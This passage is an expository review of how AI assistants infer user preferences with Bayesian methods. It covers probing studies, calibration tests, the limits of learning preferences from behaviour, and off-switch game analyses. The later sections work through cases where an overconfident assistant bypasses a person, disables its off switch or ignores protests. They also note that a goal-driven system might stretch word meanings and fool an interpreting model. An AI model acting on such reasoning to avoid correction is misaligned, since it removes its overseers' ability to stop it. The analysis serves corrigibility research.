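To test real preferences, 500 people rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose flights over five rounds. Untrained models did well with these participants from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most people like cheap flights, so a guess based on the language model's prior is often right. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose weights matched the participants' stated weights, untrained Gemma's score rose from 37% to about 60%.

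The trained models improved from round to round, and those with Bayesian teaching outperformed the Bayesian program. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models handle noise better than symbolic programs do. But this program was badly misspecified for human users. Its likelihood assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single choice that conflicts with a person's stated preferences permanently rules out those preferences. If people make such a choice one time in ten, the program will rule out the true preferences of 41% of them within five rounds. Its uniform prior also treats people as equally likely to prefer expensive flights and cheap ones. A Boltzmann likelihood and a realistic prior would correct both faults without training a language model, so the result is weak evidence against explicit layers in general.

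### Four requirements for a Bayesian model

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without holding anything like the program's beliefs. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the inside of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the one before:

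| Requirement | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|
| It recommends what the Bayesian program would | met | met |
| Its internal state contains the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes | met | met |
| Its recommendations depend on those beliefs | partly met | not met |
| It turns the beliefs into choices by expected value | partly met | not met |

On the first requirement, the model with Bayesian teaching chose the same flight as the program in 84% of cases, and the model with oracle teaching did so in 69%. The researchers count both models as passing because these rates hardly changed when the evidence came in a different order, as Bayes' rule requires. The errors were also more sensible after Bayesian teaching. When that model chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the model with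 oracle teaching.

For the second requirement, the researchers used linear probes. Gemma 2 processes text through 42 layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple formula trained to read a quantity from those numbers. From about layers 15 to 25 onwards, probes could read the trained models' beliefs about the user, but they found almost nothing in the untrained model. After four rounds, the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the program's beliefs (zero means the two probability distributions are identical) was 0.25 with Bayesian teaching and 0.40 with oracle teaching.

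Beliefs that a probe can read may not influence the output, so the researchers tried changing them. They averaged the internal states from 500 conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended this average into the model's state during other conversations. If the model relies on its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief would change the program's recommendation, and stay the same otherwise. The score weights these two cases equally, so 0.5 is about chance. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77 and the one with oracle teaching 0.52. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

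The third requirement counts as only partly met because 0.77 is well short of perfect and the belief had no single location. Changing one token in one layer had no effect, and the successful edits covered 33 tokens and eight layers. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

Another experiment restricted which parts of the conversation the model could combine. Agreement with the program fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model had to carry a running belief from one round to the next, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. The second restriction comes closer to what the model does, though neither fits. The model seems to recompute its belief from the transcript instead of storing a posterior and updating it.

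Swapping beliefs between the two models helped separate how good a model's beliefs were from how well it used them. When the oracle-taught model was given the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, its score on the injection test rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so better beliefs helped. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 with those same beliefs, so the oracle-taught model was also worse at using them. The Bayesian-taught model's score fell to 0.61 when it was given the oracle-taught model's beliefs.

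Finally, the researchers gave the explicit program the beliefs that the probes had read and had it choose the flight. Agreement with the full Bayesian program rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained with Bayesian teaching, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the model trained with oracle teaching. The model with Bayesian teaching was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from those beliefs. Its probabilities for the three flights still differed from those the program calculated from the same beliefs, so it only partly met the fourth requirement.

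### From coin flips to reasoning models

Before these experiments, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had tested a basic property of Bayesian prediction in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that a shopper's next carton of milk will be oat milk. If it imagines the next few purchases, adds them to the record and predicts again, its new predictions must still average 70%, because imagined purchases contain no new evidence. Predictions with this property form a martingale. The data–estimation pairing, which BED-LLM avoids, can break this rule.

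On simulated coin flips, most models followed the rule over short imagined sequences but drifted from it over longer ones, and GPT-4 also failed some of the short tests. The study is now of historical interest because the most capable models it tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) continues this work by tracking a model's full predictive distribution as the model adds its own outputs to the record.

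The evidence is considerably different for models that reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal first checked whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. They asked for forecasts of related events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would. Buying both bets at those prices would cost 1.05 and pay out exactly 1.

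When each question had its own chat, more than half the answers broke the rules for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. The test is strict, because the models' answers included some random variation and even tiny discrepancies counted. Still, BED-LLM collects its probabilities from many separate prompts, where violations were most common. An explicit layer can rescale 50% and 55% to add up to 100%. It would need further rules to fix a case where Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 during the year and a 90% chance that it would close below $140.

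### Calculating a posterior in the prompt

Filbry and colleagues then compared models' updates with an exact calculation in 20 Questions, with 40 target animals, and in ProteinWorld, where the model has to identify an invented protein from the results of laboratory tests. The ProteinWorld prompt gives the prior and the exact probability distribution of every measurement, so there is one correct posterior.

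Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the correct posterior after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did in both settings, and the weakest models' success rate in 20 Questions fell close to zero.

In one simple protein problem, a single measurement left two serious candidates. The correct posterior was 96.7% for one and 3.3% for the other. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave 64.3% and 35.7%, a divergence of about 0.32. It identified the right candidate but gave it odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. An assistant with this posterior would often ask an unnecessary question. With reasoning, the same model wrote out the formula for each candidate and got the exact answer.

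Across the simple protein problems, reasoning brought the divergence close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent's success throughout. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But reasoning took extra time and computation. Models often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens, and sometimes they ran out of tokens before finishing the calculation.

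Harder protein problems have no exact formula and call for simulation. The table gives one example with Gemini 2.5 Pro after two tests:

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
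| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When Gemini could only reason, it correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. When told not to simulate, it used rough shortcuts and gave two plausible proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, in effect building its own explicit layer for the task.

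Filbry and colleagues also reran BED-LLM with three current open reasoning models. A single prompt that told the model to list candidate animals, propose questions and estimate the information gain in its reasoning did as well as the full BED-LLM system, and at times better. With the older models in the original study, BED-LLM had done far better than plain prompting, and its accuracy had collapsed when it relied on unfiltered guesses. The newer models have removed most of BED-LLM's advantage over plain prompting, at least for guessing animals.

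These results test whether a model can do the arithmetic of updating more than whether it understands people. The protein prompt supplied every probability, but no one supplies the probability that a person with particular preferences would say "nothing that upsets my stomach". In 20 Questions, the reference posterior came from the model's own answer probabilities, so a model could match it perfectly and still be wrong about the animals.

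### Clarifications that don't undo a guess

The order in which preferences emerge over a conversation can also affect a language model more than it should. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods together, so the same remarks lead to the same posterior in any order. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes a polished, upbeat memo. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes but still plays down the failure.

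The researchers tested this pattern on about 300 writing, planning and coding tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. When the clear information came first, Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases and Flash in 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first and was clarified later, the rates were 42.8% and 45.7%, even though the conversations contained equivalent information. Coding suffered most, succeeding in 24.4% of cases when the ambiguous request came first, compared with 69.3% for writing. An early assumption about a program's structure affects all the code built on it, while a writer can revise one sentence at a time.

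Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary tendency to favor recent text could explain some of this. A Gemini model also judged the results. But a small follow-up supports their explanation. Telling the tested model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no remaining traces of the old interpretation.

An external record does not fix the problem if it holds only one interpretation. When the model kept a written ledger of its current understanding, its success rate barely changed (44.6%, compared with 43.2% without the ledger). The ledger also raised the judge's score for traces of abandoned interpretations from 0.177 to 0.295, the worst score of the four methods tested. Similarly, 62.5% of conversation summaries presented an open question as settled. An explicit layer in the sense used here would keep both readings of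 "review", with a probability for each, until the user clarified which one they meant.

Models' belief updates can also move further from Bayes' rule as an interaction goes on, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found in strategic games with hidden information. In the early rounds, when the updates were closest to the rule, beliefs read from inside the models followed it much better than the beliefs the models stated.

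### Keeping the beliefs outside or training them in

An explicit layer is easier to audit than a trained model. If the flight program wrongly infers that someone likes expensive flights, a developer can find the choice that led to the error and correct the likelihood. A developer can prompt a trained model to rate the user's preferences, but those ratings may have little to do with the flights it recommends. After Bayesian teaching, Qwen2.5 recommended the right flight 68% of the time, while a program using Qwen2.5's ratings was right 36% of the time. The two agreed on a flight in 35% of cases, about as often as chance. For Gemma and Llama, the agreement was 81%, so even after the same training, how well the ratings match the recommendations depends on the model.

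Probes are an alternative, but Tsvilodub and colleagues trained theirs on the Bayesian program's beliefs, so a developer needs an explicit program before building a probe. This is feasible for flights, although the program could then do the whole task without a probe. It is much harder for shopping, where no such program exists.

The trained model clearly needs less compute than methods that call a language model many times. Bayesian teaching took about an hour per model on four high-end chips, and the trained model then makes each recommendation without extended reasoning. BED-LLM took hours to play 100 games, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens for each update. For 624 possible users, though, the exact program needs less compute than any language model. The compute it needs rises steeply with the number of features. With 20 features and five possible weights for each,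 there would be about 95 trillion possible users.

The best argument for training is that Bayesian teaching improved recommendations in shopping, a domain where nobody could write down all the preferences. However, Qiu and colleagues compared their trained models only with other versions of the same models, not with a system such as GOOD or BED-LLM. We also don't yet know whether Bayesian teaching adds anything to a current reasoning model.

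For tasks with a few fixed features, the explicit program looks like the better choice, provided its likelihood allows for human error. For open-ended tasks, Filbry and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the language model does the updating, with reasoning and code, but records its probabilities in an explicit belief state that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect. The assistant would also have to act on those recorded beliefs. Untrained Gemma's recommendations matched its own stated beliefs in only 46% of cases, so a person who inspected and corrected those beliefs could not count on the next recommendation to follow them.

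## Kasparov's win over Deep Blue: assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply

Every system described so far depends on a likelihood. CLIPS assumes that people plan fairly well, the flight program assumes that they never make mistakes, and BED-LLM takes its answer probabilities from a language model. Data on behaviour cannot replace such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of watching people is enough to learn both their preferences and their typical errors.

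The result bears directly on assistance games, which Stuart Russell and his co-authors introduced in a 2016 paper. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles for beneficial machines, the third of which is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

### Three agents that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann use three symbols to describe a person. The policy π is what the person does in every situation, the reward R is what they want, and the planner p turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and a planner and reward fit that policy if p(R) = π.

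For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

Suppose a shopper buys oat milk for coffee and cow's milk for baking. Three quite different agents would do the same:

| Agent | Value of the milk it buys | Value of the other milk | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option |
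| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the less valuable option |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |

An assistant should buy the same milk for the maximiser and the opposite milk for the minimiser, while for the indifferent agent the choice of milk doesn't matter. More observations can't distinguish the three, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the shopper would do in every situation.

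In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summing over every planner p

The likelihood is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether a shopper prefers oat milk or cow's milk in coffee, and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the shopper always buys what they prefer and 0.1 that they always buy the opposite. When the shopper buys oat milk, the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.9. That number comes from the developer's assumption about planners, and a hundred more cartons would not change it, because a shopper who prefers oat milk and buys what they prefer would make the same purchases as one who prefers cow's milk and buys the opposite.

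Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about how large the loss can be when any reward is possible. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward that fit a policy can be used to compute that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Describing each of the three agents in the table takes only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest explanations. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

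A second difficulty is that negating both the correct planner and the correct reward gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour from the opposite preferences. The new pair's description differs in length from the original's by only a few symbols.

The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the three agents above, because it must also specify which choices are errors and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

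This argument is inconclusive, because the correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The laws of physics also contain information that a record of events lacks, such as what would have happened under other conditions, yet a preference for simplicity helps physicists find them.

The sign problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Physicists could harmlessly add two minus signs that cancel out, because they use the whole theory to make predictions, and those would stay the same. But an assistant takes the reward out of the pair and acts on it alone, so the sign matters. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them and predicting what they will do.

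### Russell's objection

Armstrong's online post *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, from around the start of 2023, describes how Russell questioned how much the result matters in practice. In 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won one of the games. His moves in that game fit a player who wanted to win and succeeded but also, formally, one who wanted to lose and failed. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to believe the second explanation.

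Kasparov's account supports the obvious reading, that he was trying to win. In Time's *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he wrote that he had seen the match as a chance to study machine intelligence "and of course to win", and that his strategy "worked perfectly in Game 1". But writing the essay is also behaviour, so it counts as evidence of his aims only if we assume that people usually describe their aims truthfully.

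Armstrong agrees that Kasparov wanted to win, but replies that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, and sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. The moves alone don't show whether a player is trying to win or lose. To tell, we rely on what we know about championships, prize money and parents, and on knowing that people care about US dollars more than Monopoly dollars, although both are coloured pieces of paper. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them.

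Russell's example does show that a weak assumption can help a lot. If we assume that people get what they want more often than chance, the player who tried to lose but won and the minimising shopper both become implausible. Most likelihoods in this field, including the Boltzmann-rational one, assume at least this much.

Some harder cases involve no strange planners. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand that Bob could have would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call is sensible under either explanation, but the two give her opposite preferences for this hand. Her play in other hands might show which explanation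 is right, but only to someone who already makes assumptions about how people play.

Other cases depend on what counts as a mistake. *Three anchorings: number, attitude, and taste* describes three situations in which one batch of chocolates sells for more than another. The price gap is clearly a bias if the batches differ only in an irrelevant number, and clearly a preference if one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. A middle case, involving attitude, is debatable. Limited ability can also look like a lack of interest. Edge's *Humans* gives the example of a superintelligent system that watches people fail to cure cancer and has to work out that they would still like a cure.

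### Taking the assumptions from a language model

Armstrong's proposal is that language models have absorbed these assumptions from human writing, which is full of descriptions of people's behaviour and the reasons for it. He tried three examples on GPT-3:

- Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000 and makes a slightly inferior queen move. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win.
- Kasparov makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning.
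- Someone goes red in the face and shouts insults at people. GPT-3 answered that this person didn't seem to want to help them. When Armstrong asked whether any context would change this, it suggested that the person might be making the others aware of something they had done wrong.

The answers are sensible, but the questions were easy. The second prompt states that Kasparov wanted to encourage his daughter, so the model had little left to infer. The match with Deep Blue is also famous enough for the training text to include many accounts of it. None of the answers came with the probabilities that an explicit layer would need.

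A commenter on the post repeated the prompts with davinci, an older version of GPT-3 trained without human feedback, and got varied but unhelpful answers. The version that answered well had learned from people's ratings, so its assumptions may partly reflect the raters and the instructions they received. This is in tension with CLIPS, which uses base models because their probabilities are more diffuse.

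Another commenter suggested using the language model to predict behaviour from a goal instead of inferring the goal from behaviour. Writing that infers someone's true goal from their behaviour is rare and often wrong, whereas descriptions of behaviour are common. BED-LLM and the 2024 version of GOOD use this guess-first order. Those systems already depend on Armstrong's proposal, because their likelihoods contain whatever the language model has learned about how people with a given goal behave.

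Armstrong adds a caveat about symbol grounding, the link between words and what they refer to. A model may write well about human flourishing without meaning by "flourishing" what we mean. Some commenters expected capable models to have little trouble with this. Armstrong answered that a system with a goal stated in words has an incentive to stretch their meaning, since this may make the goal easier to meet. Using a separate model to interpret the goal would help, but the system pursuing the goal could still try to fool that model.

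### What human writing contains about mistakes

People write a lot about some kinds of error. They complain about ordering the wrong size, forgetting a guest's allergy or buying too much when hungry, and psychologists have published long lists of biases. A language model can plausibly learn from this writing that a vegetarian with a chicken sandwich may have picked it up by mistake.

Writing is a poorer guide to errors that people don't notice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently, and that people have blind spots about their own. A model trained to predict text may reproduce such a bias without treating it as a mistake. To correct for a known bias, the assistant also needs an estimate of how strongly it affects this person in this kind of choice.

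People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in another cited study disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A single verdict from a language model on such a question therefore matches only some people's views.

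### Where models and people judge likelihood differently

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, compared people's everyday judgments of likelihood with those of language models. They paired each of 105 short situations, such as a drought in a region, with two possible effects, such as the crops dying or the water becoming contaminated, to make 210 inferences. A group of 328 native English speakers rated how likely the effects were from 0 to 100, and each inference received 25 to 30 ratings. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each inference 30 times using the same guide to the scale.

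The models mostly agreed with people about effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They agreed much less about effects in between, where they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 did so more often than the others. The human ratings were reliable. When new groups of people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98, and at 0.97 when the wording was slightly different.

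The models' ratings also varied far less than people's. For Gemini 3, this was true of every one of the 210 inferences. On the same 30 inferences, the researchers tried several remedies:

- Higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, added some variety. But models often produced endless strings of random tokens before they matched the human spread.
- Giving the model a different persona for each rating, such as a barista in Ottawa or a factory worker in Detroit, had little effect.
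- More reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating.

Combining all eight models' ratings on the full set brought them closer to people's ratings, but not as close as those of a second group of people.

The human spread measures disagreement between people, while the model's spread comes from asking one system repeatedly. One person asked 30 times might also vary little. The model's small spread becomes a problem when a developer uses repeated answers to represent the range of human opinion. Arcanjo and colleagues similarly found that the spread of eight answers understated the uncertainty about a stranger's preferences.

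Avoiding middle ratings affects inference more directly. Suppose people would judge a remark 50% likely from a shopper who is dairy-free and 10% likely from one who isn't. Starting from even odds, the remark should raise the probability that the shopper is dairy-free to 83%. A model that gives more extreme ratings of 80% and 5% would raise it to 94%.

The study tested judgments about the effects of events, so it doesn't directly measure judgments about motives or mistakes, and newer models may do better. Still, it tests the kind of common-sense judgment that Armstrong's proposal depends on, and the models' judgments were least like people's where people disagreed with each other. People would probably also disagree about many of the cases in which an assistant can't tell a slip from a preference.

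### Common opinion and one person's wishes

A model could match people's judgments perfectly and still misread an individual. Sorensen (2025) objects in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that most alignment research treats preferences as uniform, although they vary between people and within one person.

Suppose a shopper who has asked for dairy-free food puts butter in the basket. Most people would call this a mistake. Suppose they are right nine times out of ten, and the tenth shopper is buying the butter for a housemate. If the penalty for wrongly removing the butter is 10 points, removing it without asking has an expected penalty of 1 point, so it is better to ask if the penalty for a question is half a point. If the language model overstates the common view and gives a 99% chance of a mistake, the expected penalty appears to be only 0.1 points, and the assistant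 removes the butter without asking. It may repeat this error every week with the same shopper.

A survey of public opinion wouldn't reveal this error, because most respondents would also call the butter a mistake. The shopper could reveal it by explaining about the housemate, provided that the assistant treats the explanation as more reliable than its first reading. Treating it that way is another normative assumption. It is usually a good one, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values.

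## Whether the assistant still defers: the off-switch game with a learned prior

An assistant that assigns too high a probability to a shopper's butter being a mistake will remove it without asking. The same overconfidence can lead a machine to ignore a person who wants to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about a person's preferences can give a machine an incentive to keep its off switch working. That incentive depends on the machine's probabilities, which a language model supplies in systems such as BED-LLM.

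### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

The assistant has one action in mind, such as buying everything in a basket. The action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant has three options:

- Act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, for an expected value of E[U].
- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
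- Defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then allows the action or switches the assistant off.

Suppose the person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit lost by switching off, E[max(U, 0)], and the expected harm from acting at once, E[max(−U, 0)].

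Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the probability that U is +10 is instead 0.99, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 9.9. If the assistant is certain that the action is good, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and it has no reason to prefer either.

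As with asking about dairy before buying butter, deferring is useful because the assistant learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. This works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't be higher than the better of the two. An assistant that plans with QMDP, as CLIPS does, also lacks this reason to defer, because QMDP gives no value to information.

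### When the person sometimes makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. If p is the assistant's probability for the good outcome, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 50(1 − p), or 14p − 5. Acting at once is worth 60p − 50.

| Assistant's belief | Defer | Act at once | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% good, 40% bad | 3.4 | −14 | 0 |
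| 99% good, 1% bad | 8.86 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Bad outcome missing | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Deferring is the best option only when p is between about 0.36 and 0.98. When p is 0.99, the assistant expects deferring to lose 0.99 points because the person might wrongly block a good action, and to gain only 0.45 because the person might catch a bad one. By its own estimate, it therefore does better to bypass the person.

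If 99% is the right probability, acting at once is also best for the person on average. But if the right probability is 60%, the overconfident assistant still acts at once, and the person gets −14 on average instead of 3.4.

The assistant may carry on even when the person protests. Suppose the assistant that is 99% sure the action is good sees the person reach for the switch and could still disable it. The person would reach for the switch 90% of the time if the action were bad and 10% of the time if it were good, so the odds that it is good fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. Carrying on is still worth 11/12 × 10 − 1/12 × 50 = 5 points, compared with 0 for stopping. An assistant that was initially 60% sure would value carrying on at about −41 points and stop. If the bad outcome is missing from the hypothesis set, the assistant can only treat the protest as a mistake, however often the person repeats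 it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model, a person with the same 10% chance of blocking the good action has a less than 0.002% chance of allowing the bad one. This hardly helps. The assistant acts alone because the person might block a good action, so it still stops deferring at a probability of about 0.98.

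When the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure of U and the person's choices track it. The second is the expected loss if the person overrode the assistant's best guess just as often, but at random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

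A language model can produce either of the faulty beliefs in the table, because its stated probabilities are often extreme and its list of guesses can leave out the right one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the off-switch result requires calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are reasonably rational, and degrades if either is missing. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an assistant might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first possibility matters for systems like GOOD, where a prompted language model chooses the action and nothing ensures that it values information as the theorem assumes.

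### Too obedient or not obedient enough

In the off-switch game, the assistant's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from their orders. Each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else.

If the robot's model of the person is right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest expected value under the posterior. This policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best.

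The researchers then gave the robot wrong models. In their simulations, each action had ten features and the person's preferences were weights on them.

- A robot that was missing some of the features obeyed less than it should have. It could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.
- A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still did better than blind obedience and eventually learned the right weights.
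- A wrong estimate of how reliably the person gives orders changed the behaviour of the robot that used the full posterior. It made no difference to a robot that ignored the prior and used only the weights that best explained the orders.

Missing features can cause disobedience. Suppose an assistant describes coffees only by size and gives size a single weight. The largest cup is best if the weight is positive, and the smallest is best if it is negative. No weight makes a medium the single best choice, so when someone orders one, the assistant concludes that the person has made a mistake and brings another size. But the person may want the medium because it fits the car's cup holder, a feature the assistant's description leaves out.

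The robot that ignores its prior is also at least as obedient to a person's first order as any other robot of this kind. Suppose a prior from a language model makes the assistant 99% sure that a shopper is dairy-free, and the shopper asks for butter. If dairy-free shoppers ask for butter with probability 0.05 and others with probability 0.5, the assistant is still 91% sure that the shopper is dairy-free. With the values used earlier for butter and margarine, it buys margarine. Without the prior, it would have only the order as evidence and would buy butter.

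These results suggest that it is safer for a language model to propose too many features than too few. But Milli and colleagues' robot started with only a weak prior about the extra features. A language model that supplies a confident prior about an irrelevant feature could make an assistant less obedient.

The scoring formula can be wrong too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose formula for turning preferences into rewards contains an error. An instruction to shut down may then give the robot no useful information about which actions it will score highly, so it can lose its incentive to comply. GOOD's reward has this kind of weakness because it only counts satisfied goals. An assistant could correctly infer all of a shopper's goals and still be certain that a harmful basket was a good one.

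### A prior that both players are supposed to know

The standard assistance game assumes that both players know the distribution from which the person's preference is drawn, so the assistant's prior is correct. An assistant that starts from this prior and updates properly is right in 99% of the cases where it is 99% sure, so it makes confident mistakes only as often as it expects to.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds this assumption into a model in which the assistant learns from the person's choices. In its example, a person compares risottos with different amounts of butter. A robot infers the person's taste from these comparisons, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the usual one or let the person choose. Both players know the prior over tastes and how noisy the person's choices are. The researchers say that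 a shared prior is unlikely in real applications.

Their main conclusions match the example above. If the person never errs, deferring is always among the best options. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even if its certainty is unjustified.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's taste never deferred. Three methods that kept a probability distribution all sometimes deferred and made similar decisions, so a rough approximation of uncertainty was much better than none. QuickLAP also plans with a single best estimate, so in this game it would never defer to a driver who sometimes errs.

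Deferring requires communication, and if this carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. In the earlier example with a perfect person and a 99% chance of a good outcome, deferring was worth only 0.5 points more than acting, so a penalty above 0.5 points would remove the reason to defer. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, similarly found that the result can be undone by small changes to the assumptions that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that feedback carries no penalty. They add that an assistant may still come close to being corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off, and that this might prevent the worst outcomes.

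A language model's prior fits the shared-prior assumption poorly for two reasons. First, the person doesn't know what the prior is, and it can change with the prompt. An assistant could address this by showing its guesses and their probabilities. Second, real shoppers' preferences don't come from the language model's distribution, so the probabilities can be wrong, and showing them doesn't correct them.

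Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a partial solution for misplaced priors, such as the one that made the robot in their block-building example finish the wrong shape. Their alternative robot treats the person's moves as deliberate signals. Adding a block on top would suggest the wrong shape, so when the person adds one at the side, this robot switches to the shape they want, however improbable it seemed before.

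The proof requires that both players know the prior, that the true goal is on the list, and that each goal has its own signal, which the person can send without any loss. It also applies to the limiting case of perfectly rational players. "Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot to any listed goal, and the game has no off switch. People who aren't trying to signal could also mislead this robot. Someone who wants the other shape and sees no difference between adding a block at the side and on top might choose the side half the time, and those times the robot would confidently build the wrong shape.

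### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

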